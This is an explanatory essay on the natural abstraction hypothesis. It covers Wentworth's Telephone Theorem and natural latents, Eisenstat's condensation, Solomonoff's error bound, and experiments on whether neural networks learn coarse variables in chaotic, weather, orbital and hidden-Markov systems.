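Wentworth's annual research update, *The Plan* (2025), lists a more general result that he calls the Telephone Theorem. When a message passes through a long chain of people, each of whom hears only the previous one, the information that the latest version carries about the original can't increase, and it can't fall below zero. The losses must therefore eventually become negligible, so any information that travels a long way must be passed on almost perfectly.

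If a one-bit message passes from person to person and each has a 1% chance of reversing it, the hundredth version carries only about 0.013 bits of information about the original. Now suppose each person receives 101 copies, each with a 1% chance of error, and resets them all to match the majority. The chance that more than half are wrong is negligible, so the message can survive for an extremely long time. But the errors add about 8 bits of entropy at every step, and under a reversible law, resetting the copies must move that entropy elsewhere. Cells and libraries similarly need surroundings that can absorb the disorder they remove.

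Chaos also doesn't always destroy as much information as it does in a gas. *Classical Fractons* (2025) studies mechanical systems that are chaotic locally but don't explore all their available states. New conserved quantities emerge in their late states and keep each system as a whole from mixing. An observer could use these quantities to predict more than the usual gas variables would allow. The number of surviving quantities therefore depends on the law, which supports Wentworth's view that the size of the summary is an empirical matter.

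### Natural latents

The second claim, that different minds converge, needs a way to compare concepts in different minds. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but that nobody observes directly. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

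- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ provide no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two copies of a book from the same printing, each with its own random stains. The text is a natural latent because either copy reveals it, and someone who knows the text learns nothing about one copy's stains from the other's.

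The main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. To see why, let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, but we can calculate R from either one, and the two results must always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so M must fix the value of R.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latents are guaranteed to determine it as long as they fully explain how X₁ and X₂ are related. For example, Bob might use everything about the first book as his latent, including the stains. That is more detail than he needs, but it still contains the text. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice's latent is guaranteed to follow from Bob's only if each observable alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition. This condition is necessary because X₁ and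 X₂ each trivially satisfy mediation, so Bob could use either one as his latent.

Exact natural latents are rare. Two random bits that match 90% of the time share about 0.53 bits of information, but they have no exact natural latent, because neither bit determines anything about the other with certainty. The theorem therefore allows for errors. For example, suppose Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually match, and someone who sees one batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

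Natural latents can also connect a system's states at different times. If part of the state stays almost the same for T steps while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed, Wentworth and Lorell expect the lasting part to be a natural latent between the first and last states. Natural latents can connect separate objects too. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the general properties of dogs as a latent that individual dogs share.

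None of this requires a simplicity prior over worlds. The theorem takes the probabilities of the observations as given and applies equally to simple and complicated worlds. But it assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide their observations in the same way. It shows that such agents can translate certain concepts, which is much weaker than showing that most minds will form them. Wentworth and Lorell argue for the stronger claim only informally. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the observables are related, so they expect a mind that can pass along only a little information to tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from every observable, so they expect a mind that can't rely on any single observation to tend to track it.

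### Why do copies need a low-entropy past?

The redundancy condition requires the same information to be present in several places. By Ebtekar and Hutter's law of mutual information, any information that separate systems share now must have come from a common source in the past. The two books share a text because they came from the same press, and dogs share genes because they have common ancestors.

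Copying information from a common source also requires something blank to copy it onto. Suppose a reversible rule flips a memory bit if the source bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the source bit is 0. The memory bit ends up equal to the source bit if it starts at 0, but if it starts in an unknown random state, it stays random and the source bit can't be inferred from it.

Redundancy is a form of low entropy. A thousand copies of a typical 1,000-bit text fill a million bits of memory, but the memory's total entropy is only 1,000 bits, because one copy determines all the others. If every bit were random and independent, the entropy would be a million bits. As random disturbances damage the copies, the entropy rises toward that maximum and the copies share less information. Restoring them requires moving entropy into the surroundings, which becomes impossible once the surroundings have also reached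 equilibrium.

Some redundancy survives at equilibrium. Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as a standard example of a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and distant chunks are almost independent once we know it. Similarly, any patch of a cold magnet can show which way the whole magnet points. But these latents contain very little information. A temperature to a dozen significant figures takes about 40 bits, while a book can contain millions.

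The two kinds of abstraction therefore depend on a world's history in opposite ways. Temperature and energy summarize a gas best after it has lost all other traces of its past. Texts, species and footprints can serve as shared concepts only while the world still contains traces of where they came from, so they depend on a low-entropy beginning.

A low-entropy beginning doesn't guarantee such concepts, because the law must also turn the early order into lasting copies.

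### Do the theorems support the hypothesis?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had independently hoped for a theory like Wentworth's. The example of a gas appealed to him, where an observer who has measured the energy gains almost nothing from greater intelligence until it can simulate every molecule. But in *A rough and incomplete review*, he found that one of Wentworth's earlier theorems applied only to infinitely many variables. The world contains finitely many windows, so the theorem couldn't explain why minds would share the concept of a window. Wentworth later admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection, because it works for just two observables and gives explicit limits on the errors.

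Soares's review also objected that Wentworth's mathematics assumed that a small summary exists, when the real problem was to explain why one exists. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap, and the 2025 theorem doesn't close it. Wentworth and Lorell state that some probability distributions have no natural latent, even approximately. Whether most systems in our world have useful natural latents is still an empirical question, as is the size of the summary in the billiards argument.

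Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined the theory in detail in 2023 and shared the concern about infinite limits, which they illustrated with a spinning gear. The gear's speed matters to someone standing nearby, but noise erases all trace of it long before it could affect another galaxy. Most useful concepts apply at intermediate distances, while the Telephone Theorem describes the limit.

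They also showed that redundancy can depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always either both at position 1 or both at position −1. Each position reveals the other, so they share one bit. But we could also describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. The distance is always zero and reveals nothing about the midpoint, so the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which strongly favors describing the world one region at a time. One of the critics was unconvinced because physicists often use the center of mass. The 2025 theorem avoids the disagreement by assuming that Alice and Bob divide their observations in the same way.

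A third criticism is that the theorem ignores how hard it is to compute one latent from another. Some functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob scrambles a concept with such a function before storing it, he has all of Alice's information in a form that she can't use, but the theorem would still count his latent as determining hers. Wentworth accepted this criticism, and his 2025 update lists how minds represent natural latents as an open problem.

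The update mentions another gap, which is that natural latents may identify the variables in a high-level law, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, but provide little information about the law that connects them. This matters because Ruthenis's claim requires levels with simple laws of their own. A proof that the world is full of natural latents would still leave that part of the claim unsupported.

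### Does the observer choose the abstractions?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts mainly because the minds themselves are similar. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, however long it studies the same scene as an agent with a color camera. Goals matter too. In one example, two agents play a game on a grid of 36 randomly colored pixels, which they can turn black or white. The first scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The second scores points for black pixels in the central square and white pixels around the rim. With limited memory, the first agent will learn to distinguish top from bottom, while the second will learn to distinguish center from rim. An agent with unlimited memory could store the right move for every pixel and use neither concept.

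Wentworth replied that minds don't need the same senses or goals to converge, provided they are capable enough and have to deal with a wide range of tasks. Humans can't see radio waves or infrared light, but developed concepts for both when they became useful. In Wentworth's view, a mind that reasons correctly with little computation has to use natural abstractions. Without them, it would either need an enormous amount of computation to simulate everything in detail or reach wrong conclusions. He accepted that if capable, general-purpose minds with different goals failed to converge, this would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

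The pixel game is a weak counterexample because its colors are random. No pixel provides information about any other, so the grid has no natural latent for the agents to find, and the useful categories come entirely from the scoring rules. But the game shows that agents can rely on concepts that are not natural latents, and some human concepts may be like this. A reader of Wentworth's update suggested that love and humor depend on how human minds work and may not come naturally to an AI.

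A philosophical essay from February 2026 argues that even the gas example depends on choices that physics doesn't determine. A physicist has to choose a coarse-graining, and a different choice gives a different entropy. Explaining why entropy rises only toward the future also requires the Past Hypothesis, which doesn't follow from mechanics. Temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can have the same temperature. The essay concludes that minds may converge on concepts suited to human scales and instruments without converging on one objective description of reality.

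The point about coarse-graining applies more to entropy than to energy. Collisions conserve energy and scramble positions however one divides up the possible states. Some coarse-grainings are more useful than others, because only some let an observer predict the next cell from the present one. The argument from different microscopic bases is also weaker than it sounds. A natural latent has to summarize what the parts of one system share, but it doesn't need the same physical basis in every system.

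The objection about the Past Hypothesis is stronger, especially for concepts like trees and books. A mind can use temperature to describe a gas without knowing its history, but it can recognize a species or trust a record only in a world where copies have a common origin. Wentworth called his gas argument "territory-first", meaning that it depends on the physical system and hardly at all on the mind. A similar argument for trees and books would also depend on the early universe.

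### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's newer theory, condensation, treats concepts as a storage problem. In a review called *Condensation*, Abram Demski contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with how to encode a message when all of it has to be encoded. Eisenstat studies how to organize information when each question needs only part of it. According to *Condensation and relevance*, ordinary compression mixes all the information together, while condensation sorts it into separate pieces, so that a typical question requires looking up only a few of them.

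For example, suppose a, b and c are independent random strings of 10 bits each. Answering one question requires a and b, and answering another requires a and c. The table compares three ways of storing the strings.

| Files | Bits read to answer one question | Bits read to answer both |
|---|---|---|
| One file containing a, b and c | 30 | 30 |
| One file for each question | 20 | 40 |
| Separate files for a, b and c | 20 | 30 |

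Only the third arrangement, which puts a in its own file, is best in both columns. Both questions need the information in a. It is also the natural latent between the two answers, since each answer reveals a and the answers are independent once we know a.

Dividing a model into concepts often seems arbitrary. *A summary of condensation* notes that the division may depend on the learner's prior and on details of how the learner works. Eisenstat's result limits this freedom. According to *Elementary condensation*, it shows, roughly, that any two agents who divide the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. In the September talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) presented a model with many latent variables that differ in which observations they contribute to. This model suits a world with many overlapping concepts better than a model with a single latent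 variable between two observables does.

Condensation also helps explain why description length depends so little on layered structure. In the example, a shortest description needs about 30 bits whether it keeps the three strings apart or scrambles them together. Kolmogorov complexity measures only this total, but the usefulness of concepts depends on how a description divides the total into parts. A prior based on the total therefore can't favor a world for being easy to divide into concepts. Condensation, like the theory of natural latents, also assumes that the data already have a certain structure, and it doesn't show whether simple worlds tend to produce such data.

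### What if simplicity guarantees only one structured moment?

The natural abstraction hypothesis then loses a general argument for its first claim. We couldn't conclude from a world's short description alone that, at a randomly chosen time, it contains trees or anything else with a useful high-level summary. Even under our own physical laws, we couldn't assume that today's concepts will always apply. After the last stars burn out and the last records decay, a mind that somehow still existed would have little use for the concepts of a book or a species.

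The argument from chaos would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on lasting structure. The theorems about natural latents and condensation would still hold wherever their conditions are met. The evidence that our own world abstracts well would also stand. People have found useful summaries of chips, gases and organisms by studying them, and can keep using those summaries without showing that such summaries are typical of simple worlds.

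One structured moment may be most of what the hypothesis requires from the past. If that moment comes at the beginning and has low entropy, it provides the common sources of later copies and the blank material from which they can form. The rest depends on whether the laws keep making and repairing copies long enough for minds to learn from them. In our world they have done so for billions of years, which gives minds time to converge on the same concepts even if the order eventually disappears.

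## What follows for learned world-models?

Ruthenis wanted to use compression to learn a world-model that people can read, and the argument about simple histories served that aim. The plan is to search for the shortest description of a large body of data, which Ruthenis expects to consist of symbols and rules, with separate parts for things like molecules, cells and markets. This works only if short descriptions of our world have such parts. Ruthenis expected them mainly on empirical grounds, because people already seem to think in symbol-like concepts and science has succeeded by describing the world with them. The claim that structured histories are simpler was an attempt to explain why.

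A learner needs regularities only in the world that supplies its data, so the plan doesn't depend on that explanation. But the plan does depend on what the learner finds when it prefers short descriptions. It might find the microscopic law and the initial state, or a layered model in which coarse variables follow their own laws with some noise.

### The microscopic law or a coarse model?

A learner that sees only the position x in the multibaker map's random walk could use the coarse law, or the microscopic law with the hidden digits treated as unknown. Both give the same probabilities for the next step, so the microscopic law makes the description longer without improving any prediction. It is useful to the learner only if the hidden digits have a short description.

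Broader data can reverse this. Suppose ten coarse laws take 200 bits each, or 2,000 in total. If one 500-bit microscopic law implies all ten, and defining each set of coarse variables takes 50 bits, the total falls to 1,000 bits. A learner with unlimited computing power would then choose the microscopic law and derive the others from it. A realistic learner couldn't do most of the derivations, so it would have to store the coarse laws as well, just as a program with little time needs the glider rule in the Game of Life.

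Neither learner is certain to produce a model that people can read. The theory of condensation shows that a shortest description may mix separate concepts together. Ruthenis's plan therefore needs an extra requirement that keeps the concepts separate.

### Solomonoff's convergence bound

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that an ideal learner's errors have a fixed limit. Suppose a source μ produces a record of bits, where μ is a computable rule that gives the probability of each bit from the bits before it. The learner predicts by averaging over all such rules, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. Then, up to a constant that depends on the computer,

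Σₜ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

Here Mₜ and μₜ are the probabilities the learner and the source assign to a 1 at step t, and E is the average over the records the source could produce. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the upper bound as K(μ) ln 2 because it sums the squared errors for both possible values of the bit, which counts each error twice.

The proof uses the fact that the learner's average includes μ with a weight of about 2^−K(μ). The learner therefore gives every record at least about 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so the natural logarithm of μ's probability divided by the learner's is at most K(μ) ln 2. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each step, and each term's expected value under μ is at least twice the expected squared error at that step. The expected total squared error is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

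If μ takes 100 bits, the total is at most about 35. The learner's probability can then be wrong by more than 0.1 at no more than about 3,500 steps on average, even if the record goes on forever. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that the bound holds for every computable source, including one an adversary picked to make prediction hard.

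A coarse stochastic law can serve as μ. In an earlier example, the dice hypothesis for the random walk took 50 bits, so if the hidden digits behave like dice rolls, the learner's total squared error is at most about 17. The learner succeeds because this particular coarse law is simple, and the limit doesn't depend on the microscopic law, the number of hidden digits, or whether the prior gave structured histories more weight than others.

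The learner also succeeds if a short program generates the hidden digits. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the version of the bound for a deterministic source. The gap between 1 and the learner's probability for the correct bit, summed over all steps, is at most K(μ) ln 2, which is about 139 for a 200-bit program.

No computer can carry out the ideal learner's calculation, so the bound doesn't directly apply to neural networks. *A Technical Introduction* suggests only a loose analogy. A network starts with random parameters, much as the ideal learner starts with random programs, and training might resemble the way the learner updates its weights on those programs.

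### Does compressing the past let one predict the future?

The bound supports Ruthenis's remark that regularities inferred from the past probably still hold, but only for the source as a whole, which can include a change of law. Suppose a 100-bit law holds for about a million steps and then a different 100-bit law takes over. Specifying when the switch happens takes roughly 20 more bits, so the whole source takes about 220 bits and the total error is at most about 76. The learner soon recovers from the change, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will predict the change in advance.

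Structure can also disappear while the law stays the same. A learner with a million years of data on one star could compress the record very well with the rule that the star's brightness stays constant. Nuclear physics also explains the record and implies that the star will run out of fuel, but it takes many more bits to state. With data from only one star, a preference for short descriptions therefore favors the constant rule. The learner needs data from other stars, at different stages, before the longer theory gives the shorter total description of the data.

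A participant in the discussion with Ruthenis defended simple rules in another way, by their track record. The defense doesn't require the rule to be true or the world to be simple. Suppose someone tests a rule on m cases, all drawn independently from the same distribution. If the rule takes L bits to state, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases differs from its error rate on the tested ones by at most

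√((L ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

This bound holds for all rules at once, so it still applies if the person picks the rule after seeing the data. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.01, the error rate can differ by at most about 6 percentage points for a 100-bit rule and about 19 for a 1,000-bit rule. Short rules are more trustworthy because there are fewer of them, so one is less likely to fit the data by luck.

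The participant disliked assuming that cases are independent and come from one distribution, and hoped a weaker assumption would be enough. The original assumption is the whole difficulty in asking whether order lasts. If a structure is about to dissolve, tomorrow's cases will come from a different distribution, and the rule's past success is no evidence that it will work on them. The defense explains why a rule of thumb works while conditions stay the same, but it can't show that conditions will stay the same.

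### Long-run behavior in chaotic systems

Experiments on chaotic systems test whether real networks learn coarse regularities that persist after the details become unpredictable. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) used Chronos, a network pretrained on about 10^11 observations of many kinds but on no simulated dynamical systems. They gave it 512 points from each of 135 chaotic systems and had it predict the next 300, which covered ten Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7).

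The larger versions of Chronos made accurate forecasts for up to about one Lyapunov time. After that, individual predictions failed, but the forecasts still tended to trace the right attractor, the set of states that a system keeps returning to.

Zhang and Gilpin found a simpler explanation for this than knowledge of a coarse law. Chronos often found an earlier stretch of its input that resembled the most recent one and copied what had followed it. In *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025), they wrote a short program that does only this. It needs no training, and it beat six pretrained models at both forecasting the points and reproducing the attractor.

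Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, disputed that such models keep the long-run behavior. A forecast made by copying eventually repeats itself, which a chaotic system never does. When they ran forecasts for 10,000 steps on 54 systems, the existing models often settled on a single point or a simple cycle. Their model, DynaMix, has only about 10,000 parameters and was trained on 34 systems, but it reproduced the attractors and the mix of frequencies much better. Part of the disagreement probably comes from forecast length, since a copying program has little time to repeat itself in 300 points.

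An even smaller model, DynaBase, shows how little a forecaster needs to know. In its simplest form, it finds the past state c that is closest to the present state z, looks up the state c′ that followed c, and predicts

c′ + α(z − c).

With α = 0, the model only copies, and its forecasts end in repetition. With α above 1, it enlarges small differences at each step, as a chaotic law does, so its forecasts can also be chaotic. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) tested the model on recordings of people moving in *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems*. Its forecasts strayed less from the true long-run pattern than those of TimesFM-3, a much larger Google model, with a score of 0.2 against 2.4. However, TimesFM-3 predicted individual points more accurately.

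Good short-term prediction therefore doesn't guarantee the right long-run behavior, and how a network is trained seems to matter a great deal. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) argues that the training method matters more than the network's design. *ChaosNexus* (2025) trained a model with an added penalty for getting the overall distribution of states wrong, and without the penalty its forecasts drifted off the attractor. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) trained a network on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, and the network preserved the distribution of states in systems outside its training data.

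Coarse regularities are thus easy to learn from a chaotic record. But a forecaster can reproduce them by reusing pieces of the record, so its success is weak evidence that it has learned a law.

### Weather models and the butterfly effect

Weather models provide a larger test because the atmosphere has structure at many scales. Under the precision formula for ordinary chaos, each extra day of forecast requires the same number of extra bits. In the atmosphere, each extra day requires more bits than the last, because the smallest errors grow fastest and then spread to larger scales. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller therefore extends the forecast surprisingly little, which meteorologists call the real butterfly effect.

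Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather, a neural network that rivals the best physics-based forecasts, doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect. Small errors in its forecasts grow at the same moderate rate whatever their size. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. It compared 50 forecasts from each model, covering five days from June 26, 2021, with 50 from a physics-based model. Errors correctly spread to larger scales in all four, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly.

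In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing butterfly effect to coarse training data. They trained 12 networks of identical design on the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Some networks were trained on only the slow variables and others on both kinds. The time between successive states also varied across networks. The networks with the coarsest data forecast the slow variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Those with complete data showed something much like it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

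Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. It consists of separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect, while the 1-hour network made useful forecasts for only 2.0 days and had something close to a butterfly effect. Some of this loss may occur because the 1-hour network feeds its own output back into itself 24 times as often, which gives errors more chances to build up. The Lorenz experiments partly address this because they also varied which variables the networks were given.

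Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that a network trained on coarse data learns how the small scales affect the large ones on average, without taking on the small scales' rapid error growth. Such a network is the layered model Ruthenis hoped for, at least with two levels, and it predicts better than a model that includes more detail. However, the people who prepared the weather records chose the coarse variables, not the networks.

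### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to work backward in time, predicting each day's weather from the next day's. These networks had the same design and data as the forecasting ones, with inputs and outputs swapped. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days and backward predictions for 6.5.

It is surprising that backcasting works at all, because a physics-based simulation fails almost at once when run backward. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences going forward, so they amplify them in reverse. Coarse records leave out most of the small scales where this amplification is fastest. The Lorenz networks that showed the butterfly effect also failed at backcasting.

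Unlike a forward rule, a backward rule also depends on how likely each earlier state was, as with the random walk run backward. A backcasting network therefore has to learn how common each kind of weather was during its training years. If the climate had been different a few centuries earlier, the network could be wrong about that period even if the laws of the atmosphere were the same. People usually learn about the distant past from records such as ice cores and fossils instead of running the present backward, and a learned world-model would have to do the same.

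### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

Planetary orbits can be used to test whether a network that predicts well has learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. For a comparison model given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, it produced Newton's law every time.

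Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the experiment caused much of this failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network first had to learn which bins were adjacent, and did so only imperfectly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the network robust to its own errors. With these changes, what the network learned depended on how much of the past it was given as input.

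When the network was given only the last two positions, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force from Newton's description of an orbit almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given the last 100, it encoded the force less well, at about 0.9, but encoded the size and shape of the ellipse from Kepler's description at about 0.998. Long-range predictions were also better with 100 positions, because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points.

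An ellipse is a high-level regularity in the same sense as the energy of a gas, since its shape stays fixed while the planet moves. A learner that can see a long record therefore has good reason to use it, even though the microscopic law is simple and the system isn't chaotic. But the orbit is an exact ellipse only if the planet's sun is the only thing pulling on it. If another star passed nearby, a network that continued ellipses would predict the wrong path, while one that calculated forces could in principle add the new star's pull. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian models to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this.

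Vafa and colleagues found another kind of coarse variable in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the current board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network seemed to group boards by their legal moves. This coarse-graining is enough if the only task is to name a legal move, but it isn't Markovian, because two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones later.

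### Belief states

Other experiments, which used hidden Markov models, found networks that kept more of the information they needed. In a hidden Markov model, a machine moves at random among hidden states and prints symbols that give clues about them. Suppose a machine prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B. An observer who considers the two states equally likely and then sees a 1 should be 90% sure that the machine was in A. The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states. It contains everything in the record of past symbols that helps predict future ones, and the next belief state depends only on the current one and the next symbol.

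If a machine has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for some machines the points an observer can reach form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol from such a machine. A linear map of its internal activity reproduced the fractal. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) extended this to processes whose most compact description uses the mathematics of quantum theory or of more exotic theories. The networks' activity matched these compact descriptions better than it matched an ordinary approximation based on the last three symbols.

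The most recent work, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), bears on whether a model has separate parts. It proves that if the beliefs about two interacting agents start out independent, they stay independent as new observations arrive. If each agent has ten hidden states, a network can then store two lists of ten probabilities instead of one list of 100 for the joint states. The paper proposes that transformers trained on such interactions represent each agent in this way.

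Belief states are a good example of coarse variables that a learner finds without anyone naming them. But the researchers built the machines and knew which shape to look for. Finding an unknown set of variables in a network trained on the real world, as Ruthenis's plan requires, is much harder.

### Do different networks find the same variables?

If the world has natural coarse variables, different kinds of networks should find the same ones. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For example, vision networks of several designs all develop detectors for edges and curves.

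The philosophical essay that questioned the physics of natural abstractions offers a rival explanation for why networks agree. Networks train mostly on photographs and text that people made, at human scales and with human instruments, so they may agree because of these shared sources. Edge detectors are also close to the best way to encode any small patch of an image, so agreement on them is weak evidence that networks share concepts like "dog" or "tree". Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and chose where to point them.

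The experiments above fit both explanations. Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network with a very different design, learned the same belief-state geometry, so agreement doesn't require a shared design. But both were trained on the same process. In the Lorenz and weather experiments, networks with the same design behaved very differently when trained on data at different resolutions. A better test would train two networks on differently coarse-grained records of the same system and check whether they learn the same variables.

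### When conditions change

Coarse variables work because the details they leave out have a steady average effect, and a model learns that effect only for the conditions in its data. Zhang and Gilpin found that when they made a system's statistics drift over time, Chronos's forecasts got steadily worse. Weather networks do poorly on extremes more severe than any in their records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing small scales may be partly responsible, and they see a greater risk in using such networks to project climate change.

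A learner does better when it is given the variables that drive the change. Hemmer and colleagues used a system that moves back and forth between regular cycles and chaos as one parameter slowly varies. Given the parameter's future values, DynaBase switched between the two kinds of behavior at the right times, but TimesFM-3 failed with the same information. Hemmer and colleagues expect performance to fall, however, when the driving variables leave the range the model has already seen.

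A readable world-model could show this weakness by listing the lower-level conditions each high-level rule depends on, so that people would know when to stop trusting the rule. For example, the rule that a star shines steadily would come with an entry for the star's remaining fuel. The learner couldn't get that entry by compressing the star's past brightness, so it would need the microscopic law, or at least data from stars that had already burned out.
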